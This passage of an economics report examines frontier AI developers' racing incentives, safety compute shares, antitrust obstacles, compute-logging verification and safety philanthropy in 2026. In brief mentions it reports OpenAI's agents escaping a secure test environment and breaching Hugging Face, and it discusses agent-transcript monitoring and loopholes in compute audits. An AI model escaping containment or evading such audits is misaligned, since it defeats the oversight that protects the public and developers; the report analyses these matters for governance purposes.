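| Four developers, prize of 3B | 95% | 81% |
| One of three almost stops and the others respond | 35% at each of the others | 57% |
| A common rule for all three | 0.06% | 6% |

Gan took the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and assumed the 50%, so the direction of these changes deserves more weight than their size. Cutting the prize by two-thirds slows the race a lot, but cutting B by two-thirds as well leaves it exactly as fast as before, for the same reason as in the 2013 model. Easy switching between AI models also slows the race, because arriving first matters less for the prize if customers can move to a later model. Halving the effect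 of a head start slows the race as much as the smaller prize does. But Gan leaves out the money developers earn from customers during the race, so a developer in this model can't run short of cash, and thin margins never force it to hurry.

In Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, two firms can change speed at any time and respond to each other. Each firm's profit grows at a rate α as its own models improve and shrinks at a rate β as its rival's do. Safety knowledge advances at a speed g, a fraction of the firms' top speed. Whenever the better of the two firms' models is ahead of safety knowledge, there is a risk of a disaster that ends both firms' profits. If that risk is constant, at λ, then

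- pacing, in which both firms stay level with safety knowledge, can last if λ is at least (1 − g)(α − β)
- racing can last if λ is at most (1 − g)α.

With α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5, these limits are 0.5 and 1. If λ is 0.9, both outcomes are possible, and each firm's choice depends on what it expects from the other. If better models then add less to profit, so that α falls to 1.6, the upper limit drops to 0.8 and permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium. Here too, halving profits at every level of capability would change neither limit. If Garicano and Saa-Requejo are right that a slightly better model rarely helps an organisation much, that favours pacing.

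These models mostly leave out the price of compute. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) finds that among similar competitors, more expensive compute promotes safety only if performance scales faster than safety as spending grows. Under the same condition, cheaper compute would reduce safety, but it would increase safety if safety work scaled faster. The condition concerns how well safety work can use compute, not how much profit a developer makes.

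Customers can also give developers a reason to spend on safety. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026), businesses that use a model bear some of the cost of its failures, so they pay more for access to a safer one. Competition among those businesses generally raises the developer's investment in safety. This incentive covers only the harm that customers notice and pay for, which would be a small part of the cost of a catastrophe.

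### The reinvestment trap

A developer with high revenue is still under pressure to race if it has to spend every gain on the next model. Garicano and Saa-Requejo argue that the leading developers are in this position. They cite Epoch AI's estimate that frontier training costs have grown roughly 2.4-fold a year over the past decade, and they expect any developer that takes profits instead of reinvesting them to lose its lead.

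Suppose a developer earns $10 billion from customers this year, after the cost of serving them, and spends $8 billion training its next model. If earnings double each year and training costs rise 2.4-fold, the $2 billion left over shrinks to $0.8 billion next year and becomes a shortfall of about $6 billion the year after. By then the developer's earnings have quadrupled, but it has nothing left to spend on safety unless it trains a smaller model or finds new investors.

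Garicano and Saa-Requejo's historical example is EMI, a British electronics and music company that invented the CT scanner in the early 1970s. Its chief engineer on the project won a Nobel prize in 1979. By 1980 the company needed rescuing because, by their account, it had put all its scanner revenue back into staying ahead.

In 1986 the economist David Teece gave a different explanation for EMI's failure in the CT scanner business. He argued that hospitals needed training and servicing for such a complicated machine, and that established medical equipment suppliers were better placed than EMI to provide them. If he was right, spending less on research would not have saved EMI, and the AI developers most at risk today are those competing with Microsoft and Google without their own office software or cloud service.

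The parallel with scanners is closest in how developers spend new money. About 80% of Anthropic's extra revenue in the third quarter of 2026 went on extra compute. The parallel is weakest on finance, since Anthropic had raised far more from investors than it had spent. Unlike a scanner, a leading model can help build its successor, which makes reinvestment more likely to pay off and harder to stop.

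Racing between developers weakens the link between profits and safety funding, whether profits rise or fall. If all developers earn more, each may spend the gain on keeping up with the others instead of on safety. If all earn less, they can all cut their training budgets without any of them losing ground, so they need not cut safety funding. A developer whose earnings fall while its rivals' do not is in a much worse position, because it would lose ground by cutting its training budget alone.

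### What developers did in 2026

According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic told investors in its October registration document that its core plan is to have AI improve AI, and that it expects to lose to rivals if the plan fails. It was willing to act alone in letting outside evaluators work inside the company, but would slow its research only as part of an industry-wide effort.

On September 12, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that commercial incentives could spur a race to the bottom, and that developers had to slow the improvement of their models so that work on the risks could keep up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly agreed the same day.

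Later that month, Nvidia and five developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, promising internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and oversight by an independent board committee. Gan points out that the accord is voluntary, has no penalties and sets no limit on speed, so each developer gains as much as before from going faster.

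Anthropic then slowed down by itself, to a degree. On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Anthropic wanted to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, the numbers that make up the model. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, and called it very substantial in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. As an experiment, Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

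A six-week delay could use up almost half of a three-month lead. But smaller-scale research continued, and the AI Futures Project estimated in December that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. If that is right, the delay barely reduced Anthropic's lead and gave the public little extra time.

Amodei also proposed legislation that would require risk assessments, outside testing and on-site evaluators at every frontier developer, and would let the government block risky training. Developers would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. On-site evaluators address a problem that Fudenberg and Koh identify. If a developer can keep a new model secret for a while, it can build a lead before its rivals notice, which makes any agreement to slow down harder to sustain.

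### The antitrust obstacle

Competitors who agree to slow down may be breaking the law. On September 18, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California on behalf of all paying subscribers. They argue that public statements by the companies' executives amounted to an agreement to improve their products more slowly than competition would require, and that this left subscribers with less for their money (Huamani 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*).

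The plaintiffs oppose a private agreement between rivals, but they accept that any company may slow down by itself. They also do not object to companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation, according to Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). Amodei had anticipated this difficulty and asked the government to mediate talks between developers, or at least to enable them.

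The plaintiffs accept restraint by a developer acting alone, but in Gan's model, one developer that almost stops its capability research achieves 27% of the reduction in risk that a common rule would bring. A law setting such a rule would avoid most of the antitrust problem, because developers would be obeying the government rather than agreeing among themselves. Gan also suggests treating standards for safety and the pace of research differently from agreements on prices or output, though slower research does mean customers wait longer for better models.

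### Whether warnings protect profits

Some critics think developers warn about AI because the warnings are good for business. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) noted that Anthropic suggested a possible slowdown days after filing confidentially to go public. It added that critics had long accused the company of "doom marketing", or advertising its products by describing their dangers. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that commercial incentives make the risks worse but objected that the rules were coming from the company that was winning. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, pointed out that American developers were warning about AI just as cheaper Chinese open-weight models eroded their commercial advantage.

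The charge that safety rules favor leading developers has some economic logic. A rule that slows everyone equally keeps the leader ahead, and audits and risk assessments are a smaller burden for a company with billions in revenue than for a new rival. If such rules kept competitors out and raised margins, the remaining companies would have more money for safety. They would also have more to gain from winning, which would encourage racing unless the rules limited speed too.

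Amodei replies that Anthropic has often given up revenue or part of its lead for the sake of its mission. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, only partly accepts this, since Anthropic sometimes makes these sacrifices and sometimes does not. The details of the proposal are better evidence of the company's motives than its own account. Amodei wants states to remain free to pass stricter laws and developers to stay liable for harm even when they comply with the new rules. A company mainly seeking protection would have little reason to ask for either.

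Developers can also benefit from rules that address a real danger. Bueno de Mesquita told UChicago Harris that firms may support common rules because those rules relieve the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep pace with rivals. Even a developer that cared only about profit could sincerely want a limit on the pace of development, if it applied to everyone. Whether a particular rule lowers risk or mainly keeps out competitors depends on what it requires and of whom, not on its sponsor's motives.

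### Why developers race

Low margins are a poor explanation for the race between developers. Anthropic had well over $100 billion when it told investors it would not pace the frontier alone, and Google, which can draw on profits from its other businesses, also competes at the frontier. Having more money may still make developers somewhat more cautious. Anthropic chose its delay without an incident forcing it to, whereas OpenAI, which was losing billions of dollars, paused training for two weeks after an incident involving Hugging Face, as Kahn (2026) reported. Fortune reported a second pause in September, after OpenAI's agents again escaped a secure test environment. Two companies are too few to show that the difference in their finances mattered.

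Rivalry with China influences governments more than it influences the order in which American developers release models. The White House called its 2025 AI plan "Winning the Race", while Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that the United States should not be running this race. Amodei estimates that American developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models and are usually closer than that to one another. A rule covering only American developers could therefore relieve the most immediate pressure, which comes from one another, but Chinese models would limit how long the rule could hold American developers back.

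The combination of close rivals and a large expected prize for being first best fits the developers' behaviour. It explains why executives call for a common slowdown but refuse to stop alone, and why Anthropic's delay lasted weeks rather than a year. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) offers some support. Participants who were behind chose unsafe development more often than those who were ahead, and pairs who had both chosen it tended to continue. However, they were playing a game, with less to lose than a company's board.

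Close competition does not always make developers rush. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows that a firm may hold back so that its rivals discover a new technology's problems first. That motive is weak for a developer that expects the first self-improving AI to decide who wins. Anthropic's business plan comes close to relying on that assumption.

A developer competing for the lead would have less reason to race if the winner gained little more than the runner-up, which could happen if customers switched easily and better models added little to profit. A fall in compute's share of income would not be enough to make it ease off. Abundant compute could let followers catch up faster, leaving the leader less time to test its models. Profits might then fall across the industry without slowing the race.

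## What developers spend on safety and where the money comes from

Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6% of its research and development (R&D) compute in the week of July 13 to 20, 2026. It published the estimate on September 17 in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Denain and Wu (2026) note in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that companies rarely disclose how they divide their compute.

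Developers use R&D compute to train the models that customers use, but also to run experiments, generate training data and train models they never release. Denain and Wu estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024, but only about $500 million of it on the final training runs of released models. If OpenAI had spent 6% of the total on safety, that would have been about $300 million, more than half of what it spent on those final runs.

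### What the 6% leaves out

Anthropic considers its estimate conservative. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, the estimate excludes the compute that runs safety classifiers, which are models that check for misuse, and work that makes models both safer and more capable. Research on getting a model to admit what it doesn't know, for example, might not count, because it also makes the model more useful. Safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model does, so safety's share of staff time could be well above 6%.

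Safety accounted for about 12% of the R&D that AI itself carried out. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) instead describes the 12% as the share of all R&D compute that went to AI-driven work, probably by mistake.

Safety's share of compute in a single week may also be unusual. If safety teams use 60 units every week and all R&D uses 1,000, safety's share is 6%. When a big training run ends and total use drops to 500, the share doubles to 12%.

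Developers could also draw the line between safety and capability research in different places. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, propose counting doubtful cases as capability research, so that a company can't avoid a limit by relabeling its work. This rule suits a regulator, but it makes safety's share look smaller. Anthropic chose to publish compute figures partly because compute is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). The 6% figure is self-reported for now, but Anthropic plans to let independent evaluators monitor it. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, wants auditors to check regular reports from every frontier developer.

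### The share in dollars

Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026. If half of that went to R&D, safety's 6% share of the R&D half would be $0.3 billion, or 1.8% of the quarter's $17 billion in revenue. The table shows how much this estimate depends on the assumption that R&D received half.

| Assumed R&D share of compute spending | Safety compute per quarter | Share of revenue |
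|---|---|---|
| 30% | $0.18 billion | 1.1% |
| 50% | $0.30 billion | 1.8% |
| 70% | $0.42 billion | 2.5% |

Salaries and classifiers would come on top. Classifiers could matter a lot. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, made up an example of what a developer might disclose:

| Use | Share of all compute |
|---|---|
| Capability R&D | 64% |
| Serving customers | 21% |
| Idle | 7% |
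| Other R&D, including safety | 4% |
| Safeguard classifiers | 4% |

In this hypothetical company, non-capability work uses about 6% of R&D compute, close to Anthropic's figure for safety. Adding the classifiers would raise the total from 4% of all compute to 8%.

Growth in the total budget has probably mattered more for safety funding than safety's share of it. Josh You, in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, estimates that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023. If safety had always received 3% of compute spending, it would have received $13 million in 2023 and would now receive about $1.2 billion a year. Because total compute spending is quadrupling each year, safety's compute budget would keep growing unless its share fell by at least three-quarters in a year.

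### Safety's share of publications

Finke (2026), in *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?*, tried to measure the same thing from outside by counting publications. Finke collected 59 posts from OpenAI's blog, 86 from Anthropic's and 233 papers from Google DeepMind's index, and had a Google Gemini model judge from each title whether the work was about safety. Up to the end of 2025, safety's share rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at Google DeepMind and fell at Anthropic. Finke had not expected the fall, and concluded that Anthropic's reputation as the safety company mostly dates from around 2023.

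The samples are small. Anthropic's 86 posts cover five years, or about 17 a year. If half of 17 posts are about safety, the 90% margin of error is around 20 percentage points either way. Finke also points out that a blog post on a company's front page is not equivalent to a paper in an index.

Readers of *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* raised a more basic problem, which is that developers publish a good deal of their safety work but rarely publish the research that makes their best models more capable. Suppose a developer has 20 safety projects and 80 capability projects, and publishes 15 of each. Safety then makes up half of its publications but only a fifth of its projects. Another reader noticed that Anthropic puts many safety posts only on a separate alignment blog, which the count did not include. Google DeepMind's safety share looks low partly because the company also publishes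 a lot of ordinary science. The trend at Anthropic could therefore reflect a change in what the company publishes, and where, rather than in what it spends.

### OpenAI's 20% pledge

In July 2023 OpenAI promised a much larger share than 6%, pledging 20% of the compute it had secured by then, over four years, to a new Superalignment team that would look for ways to control AI systems much smarter than people. The team lasted less than a year. Its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI moved the remaining members into other research groups. Leike wrote that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute and that safety had taken second place to "shiny products". *Fortune* reported the same month, citing people familiar with the team, that it had never received close to 20% and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips.

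Even if OpenAI had kept the promise, the share would have shrunk quickly, because 20% of the compute secured by mid-2023 is a fixed amount. You estimates that OpenAI's spending on compute triples every year. At that rate, 20% of one year's spending in 2023 would equal 2.2% of spending in 2025 and 0.7% in 2026.

OpenAI was not short of money at the time. Microsoft had agreed to a multibillion-dollar investment six months before the pledge, and revenue was growing fast. But according to Leike and *Fortune*, the team lacked priority when OpenAI allocated chips.

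### What safety research competes with

A safety team that wants more chips has to take them from capability researchers or from customers. Profit affects how many chips the company can buy in total, but the company still has to divide them among these uses. This is a real sacrifice while chips are scarce. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reported in April that even record investment was not buying enough capacity to meet demand.

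For a developer in that position, the cost of safety compute is what the chips would otherwise have earned. If half of Anthropic's compute spending in the third quarter went to serving customers, each dollar spent serving them brought in about $3.40 of revenue, so the $0.3 billion of safety compute could have earned about $1 billion. That is probably too high, since the next customer in line may pay less than the average one, but the true cost is likely to be well above $0.3 billion. If chips were plentiful, the company could serve every customer and still rent more chips for its safety team, so safety compute would cost only the rent. Abundance would therefore cut the cost of safety compute both by making chips cheaper and by letting the company use them for safety without turning customers away.

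Taking the chips from capability research costs time instead. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula in which

progress = labour^0.55 × compute^0.45.

Suppose a developer doubles safety's share of R&D compute from 6% to 12% without moving any staff. Capability research then gets 88% instead of 94%, and by this formula it slows by about 3%, or 11 days in a year. Raising safety's share to 20% would slow it by 7%, or nearly four weeks. A developer only a month or two ahead of its closest rival might hesitate to accept a four-week delay, but 11 days is a modest delay for twice the safety compute.

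In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, Gan (2026) compares two ways of freeing compute for safety research by how much customers lose under each. Taking it from customers doesn't change when new capabilities arrive. Taking it from capability research delays them, which allows more time to build safety knowledge but makes customers wait for better models. If finishing the capability research would improve customers' service enough, they lose less by giving up some compute now. Otherwise, some compute should come from capability research as well. In Gan's main case, where the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75%, moving compute from customers to safety early on lowers that chance to 51%. The best rule Gan tested that also cuts capability research lowers it by less than one additional percentage point. The 75% is again an assumption, so the small gap between the two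 rules is more informative than either percentage.

### Able to pay, but willing?

At the rate in the illustration, Anthropic's safety compute costs $1.2 billion a year. The company could afford several times as much, since that is less than 1% of the $146.6 billion it had in cash, investments and credit at the end of September.

Anthropic's legal form allows it to spend more on safety. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) explains that the company is a public benefit corporation and must balance its stockholders' financial interests with the interests of people its conduct affects and its stated purpose of developing AI responsibly. A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company can elect a majority of the board, and the founders hold 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Outside shareholders would therefore find it hard to force a cut in safety spending, but this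 structure doesn't set a minimum for it.

Mowshowitz thinks the filing plays down how much Anthropic would give up for safety, perhaps to sound like a normal company to investors. An AI Now Institute headline, *Anthropic loosens safety pledge to compete with its AI peers*, is about the company's responsible scaling policy. Sarah Myers West, the institute's co-executive director, says Anthropic originally promised to stop building models if their abilities outran the company's ability to control them. The reason given in the headline is competition, and Anthropic's revenue was growing very fast in 2026.

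Lack of money is only one of several reasons companies have cut safety teams. The clearest financial case is Twitter, which was not a frontier developer. In November 2022 it dismissed about half its staff, including most of a team that studied harm from its algorithms, and its new owner, Elon Musk, said the company was losing over $4 million a day. Microsoft was highly profitable when it closed its ethics and society team in early 2023, as part of 10,000 layoffs. The newsletter Platformer reported that when Microsoft shrank the team earlier, an executive told its members that the company's leaders wanted to get OpenAI's newest models to customers very quickly. OpenAI's revenue was growing when it closed its Superalignment team, and the company said it was integrating the team's work more deeply across its research.

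Some changes that look like cuts only move resources from one safety project to another. In May 2026 Anthropic postponed the first phase of a project called "Moonshot R&D" from May 15 to September 30. It wanted to use the resources for a broader goal called "Leveling up across the board", which it expected to do more for safety.

These cases show that healthy finances have not been enough to protect safety teams, but they don't show that money is irrelevant. Most of them happened while the industry was growing, so they offer little evidence about how a frontier developer would behave if its income collapsed.

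### Cheaper compute and the cost of safety research

The more easily researchers can use extra compute in place of extra staff, the further a safety budget goes when compute gets cheaper. Tadepalli's formula describes software progress in general. If it also holds for safety research, a team with ten times the compute and the same staff would make 2.8 times as much progress.

In the earlier tenfold example with an elasticity of 0.5 across the economy, a safety team whose budget fell by 89% could do only about a fifth as much work as before if it needed staff and compute in fixed proportions. Under Tadepalli's formula, it could do about 80% as much. The formula has an elasticity of one, which lies between Whitfill and Wu's two conflicting estimates for AI research, so the true figure could be higher or lower.

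Safety work may well be limited more by a shortage of skilled people than by compute. 凤凰网 reports that one of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its own AI agents flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further checks, and that about 50 of the most urgent ones go to human reviewers. Cheaper compute would let Anthropic check far more transcripts by machine, but it would not add reviewers. If agents did ten times as much work and people still had to read the same fraction of it, Anthropic would need ten times as many reviewers.

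Testing can also get more expensive as models grow. If the price of compute halves but the next model needs twice as much compute to answer a question, a test with a million questions costs the same as before. A more capable model may need more questions too, since it can do more things that might go wrong. Some research avoids this by using small models, but a team checking whether a new model is safe to release has to test that model.

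AI could ease the shortage of people by doing more of the research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the company delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems. According to 凤凰网, Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D work in August, up from under 1% in February, though it did none of the work entirely on its own. If AI agents could do most safety research, nearly all of its cost would be compute, and the team in the tenfold example could do far more work than before even on the smaller budget. But capability researchers would have the same agents. Tadepalli argues that when researchers get more done, their company has a strong incentive to give them more compute too, because they have more ideas to test. Safety teams would then be able to use more chips, but they would also face more competition for them.

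### When revenue falls

If Anthropic's quarterly revenue halved to $8.5 billion while its costs stayed at the third-quarter level of about $17.6 billion, it would lose $9.1 billion a quarter. The money and credit it had at the end of September would cover those losses for about four years without new investment. That estimate is optimistic because its compute commitments would grow in the meantime, but a year or two of such losses would not have to force cuts to the safety budget.

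The reason revenue had fallen would also matter. If customers left, Anthropic would have idle chips that it was still paying for under long contracts. Lending them to safety researchers would cost almost nothing, so withdrawing them would save almost nothing. If customers stayed but paid half as much for each token, the chips would be just as busy and the safety team would still have to compete for them. A price war among developers looks more like the second case.

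If investors kept funding the losses, they would gain influence over how the company spent their money. Investors who pay for growth may want chips to go to the next model or to customers. Some might accept a large safety budget as protection against a disaster that would wipe out their investment. Investors probably have more influence at OpenAI than at Anthropic, because OpenAI depends on them more.

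If revenue and investment both collapsed, the company would have to cut costs quickly. Stopping all safety compute would reduce the $9.1 billion quarterly loss by $0.3 billion, or about 3%, so most of the savings would have to come from elsewhere. The largest flexible cost would probably be training and experiments. If the company cut R&D compute from $5 billion a quarter to $1 billion and left safety's share at 6%, safety compute would fall to $60 million. Keeping it at $0.3 billion would require raising safety's share to 30% while every other research team was shrinking.

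The cuts would probably fall unevenly on safety work. Classifiers that block misuse help retain business customers and avoid lawsuits, so a company that needs revenue has a reason to keep them. Research on controlling models that don't exist yet brings in no revenue for years. A developer that could no longer afford to train stronger models would need less of that research for its own products, but rivals that could still afford to would need it just as much.

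## Safety funding that does not depend on developers' profits

A rule that reserved a share of every developer's chips for safety research would keep safety teams supplied with compute even if chips earned very little. In the earlier example where the cost of compute falls by 90% and σ is 0.5, customers use 3.3 times as much compute but spend 67% less on it. If safety teams always got 5% of developers' compute, and developers' total compute grew in line with customers' use, safety teams would also have 3.3 times as much.

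Developers could comply with a common rule without spending more, by moving chips from capability research to safety. A developer that did this alone would fall behind its rivals, but a common rule would slow them too.

The White House accord of September 2026 sets no minimum for safety compute, as Gan points out. In 2024, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues urged developers to devote at least a third of their R&D spending to making AI safe and its use ethical. Anthropic estimated that safety accounted for 6% of its R&D compute.

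### Whether customers or researchers give up the compute

Gan compares taking safety compute from customers with taking it from capability research. The comparison covers the period between the arrival of AI that automates programming and the arrival of AI that outperforms top human experts, which lasts 18 months without intervention. In this scenario, a developer gives 50% of its compute to capability research, 5% to safety and 45% to customers, and its total compute doubles every six months. A regulator tries to minimise the chance of catastrophe, defined as a permanent loss of human control over AI. The regulator may not delay any capability by more than 12 months or reduce service to customers by more than a set amount.

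Safety research builds up knowledge that lowers all later danger. At the starting share, each month of work cuts that danger by about 8%. If s is safety's share of compute, the speed of learning, compared with its speed at the starting share, is

learning = 0.5 + 0.5√(s/0.05).

Half of the learning needs no dedicated compute because it comes from models already in use. Tripling safety's share from 5% to 15% therefore speeds up learning by only 37%.

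Customers also get diminishing returns from compute. The value of their service rises with the square root of the compute they get, so cutting their share from 45% to 35.2% reduces that value by 11.5%. Giving the difference to safety lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 58%. For the same loss of service, the developer can lower it to 51% by starting with over a third of its compute in safety and returning to 5% halfway through. Acting early works better because customers lose less when chips are fewer and models weaker, and because safety knowledge gained early lowers the risk from then on. If the chance of catastrophe is 25% without either change, the same early shift lowers it to 14%.

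Each percentage point of compute taken from capability research delays the end of the period by about three days. This gives safety work more time, so the point reduces danger by 25% more than one taken from customers. But customers also wait longer for the compute that will become available when the research finishes.

The cheaper source depends on how much of that released compute customers can use. If they can use all of it, their share jumps to 95% at the end, so delay is expensive and they should give up compute now. If they can use none of it, their share only returns to 45%, and research should give up some compute as well. The break-even share is 63.5%. Gan derives it from the condition that research is cheaper when

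√(customers' share afterwards / 35.2%) < 1.343,

which means that finishing would raise the value of customers' service by less than about 34%.

If the regulator accepts a larger loss of service, more of the compute should come from research, because each further cut to service hurts customers more than the last. The table gives the chance of catastrophe under the best rules Gan found.

| Service customers give up | Only customers give up compute | Research may too; customers can use all released compute | Research may too; customers can use none |
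|---|---|---|---|
| 11.5% | 51.0% | 51.0% | 50.1% |
| 34.5% | 36.0% | 33.9% | 28.2% |
| 69.1% | 30.0% | 21.1% | 14.5% |

These percentages depend on assumptions that nobody can test yet. Gan assumed the 75% and chose the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start would cut that figure to 40%. Gan also assumed that the danger ends once AI outperforms top experts, perhaps because an AI still under control could help align its successors. In a test where the danger continued, a constant rule that reduced customers' service by 11.5% left a 99% chance of catastrophe.

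Whether customers or research should give up compute depends heavily on how quickly extra compute loses its value to customers. Gan's square-root relationship corresponds to a price elasticity of demand of 2. At an elasticity of 1.33, the break-even share rises to 240%. A share can't exceed 100%, so research should always give up some compute. Gan cites estimates that put the short-run elasticity for tokens just above one, close to the apparent elasticity in Ramp's spending data.

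Research should also give up compute if it starts with more than 64% of the total. At least 73% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to uses other than serving paying customers. That 73% includes free users and internal use, so research's share could be below 64%. Still, current evidence mostly supports taking the compute from research.

In Gan's model, which leaves out money, total compute keeps doubling no matter how much the rule costs. A developer with thin margins might instead buy fewer chips, and a fixed share would then give safety teams less compute than in the model.

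### Checking what the chips are doing

According to Gan, the AI Futures Project wants minimum shares of compute set aside for customers and for transparent safety research. It would also cap risk each month and limit which models developers can use for research. To enforce these minimum shares, a regulator would have to know what each developer's chips were doing.

Dean and Larsen propose that developers log all their compute, but they do not set a minimum for safety. In their example of a slowdown, capability research falls from 66% of compute to 20% and customers get 51%, which leaves 29% for safety and everything else.

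For each R&D job, the log would record its owner, chips, running time, code, data, and any other jobs or AI agents it starts. The developer would convert compute from different chips into a common unit, then use AI and human reviewers to separate capability research from everything else. Capability research that also improves safety would still count as capability research. The developer would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with an estimated error rate and descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects outside capability research. An independent auditor would check them.

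Dean and Larsen concede that this basic version is too weak to verify a slowdown. Executives could lie, or employees could conspire without their leaders knowing. Two of the loopholes that worry them most don't require deliberate deception. A developer could do capability research on outside compute that its logs miss, or staff could label capability research as something else. The logs would also lack transcripts for customers whose data the developer doesn't keep. Dean and Larsen want the figures to appear where false statements carry legal liability, such as in financial reports.

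By one estimate, stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all compute, auditors could confirm a cut in capability research from 66% to 20%, but they couldn't tell whether safety was getting 5% or nothing. They could verify a minimum for safety only if it were much larger or the auditing were much more precise.

Mislabelling may matter more than uncertainty about how well safety research works. Gan tested constant rules that a regulator has to choose in advance and that reduce customers' service by 11.5%. When safety work did not advance capabilities, uncertainty about its effectiveness raised the chance of catastrophe by at most 0.15 percentage points, compared with an informed choice from the same rules. When safety work might also advance capabilities, the increase could reach 5.9 points, even if customers could use all the released compute.

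### Foundations and gifts of AI shares

Redwood Research, a nonprofit that investigated the breach of Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents, runs on a $36 million grant. Stan (2026) reports in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* that the grant came from Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy. Most of Coefficient Giving's money has come from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna, so a fall in AI developers' profits would not necessarily reduce its funding. Stan expects much more money for AI safety to become available once two AI companies go public.

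The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, already has far more on paper. At the end of 2025 it held $140.2 billion in OpenAI shares and $26.8 billion in rights to more shares, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights* (2026). It made about $41 million in grants that year, or 25 cents for every $1,000 of assets. According to a Chinese news report, 钛媒体's *OpenAI非营利基金会资产达1670亿美元，成为美国资产规模最大的慈善机构* (2026), the foundation approved $1 billion in grants over the eight months to December 2026 and has paid out several hundred million dollars.

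Only some of this goes to safety. The OpenAI Foundation lists three programmes, covering life sciences, civil society and "AI resilience", which supports technical work on reducing AI's risks. It has announced large sums for the other two, including more than $125 million in grants for scientific datasets (Mahajan and Trefethen, *Public Data for Health*, 2026) and $50 million for 163 local nonprofits (OpenAI Foundation, *Supporting Communities*, 2026). The safety researcher Paul Christiano joined the foundation's board in September, which may shift its priorities.

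Anthropic's giving could become larger still. Canelakes (2026), in *'Voluntary, revocable'*, describes three sources, all paid in Anthropic shares:

- a Public Benefit Fund with 5% of the company, worth about $74 billion on November 23
- employees' pledges of about $23 billion, plus about $53 billion in matching gifts from the company, at $95 a share
- the seven founders' promise to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the initial price of $83.

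The founders' promise is not legally binding. Most employees can't sell or give away the bulk of their shares until spring 2027, and some founders' shares may stay locked until late that year. Donations can also sit for years in donor-advised funds, which hold money for charity but don't have to pay out a minimum amount each year.

Anthropic has not earmarked the Public Benefit Fund for safety. Its *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) explains that safety research stays inside the company because it has commercial value as well as public benefit. The fund might instead make large donations to traditional nonprofits or give money directly to groups of people, such as workers who lose their jobs to AI. Employees can choose safety charities, but many other charities will also ask for their support. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that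 nonprofits working on global health and animal welfare are already seeking some of the money.

### Why gifts of shares can fall before revenue does

A share is worth what investors expect the company to earn in future. Suppose a developer will make no profit for five years, then $150 billion in the sixth year, with profit growing 3% a year after that. If investors want a 9% return, the company is worth

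150 / (0.09 − 0.03) / 1.09⁵ = $1,625 billion.

Now suppose a rival releases a cheap model, and investors conclude that competition will hold the company's profit in the sixth year to $30 billion. The company's value immediately drops by 80%, to $325 billion. Its revenue this year may not have changed, and its revenue in the sixth year could still be as high as investors had expected, but with a profit margin of 6% instead of 30%. A charity that had been promised shares worth $10 billion would now receive shares worth $2 billion.

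The value of share-based giving can change within days. According to Canelakes, the Public Benefit Fund, employees' pledges and matching gifts were together worth about $156 billion on the day Anthropic's shares began trading and $144 billion two trading days later.

Anthropic designed its fund to grow faster than the company. Its board may add another 2% of the shares for every 50% rise in the share price above a baseline. If the baseline is $83, as TechCrunch reported, the board could next add shares at $124.50. The fund would then be worth about $148 billion, double its value on November 23, although the share price would have risen only 42%. If the price never reached $124.50, the fund would stay at 5% of the company, which could be worth far less than it is now.

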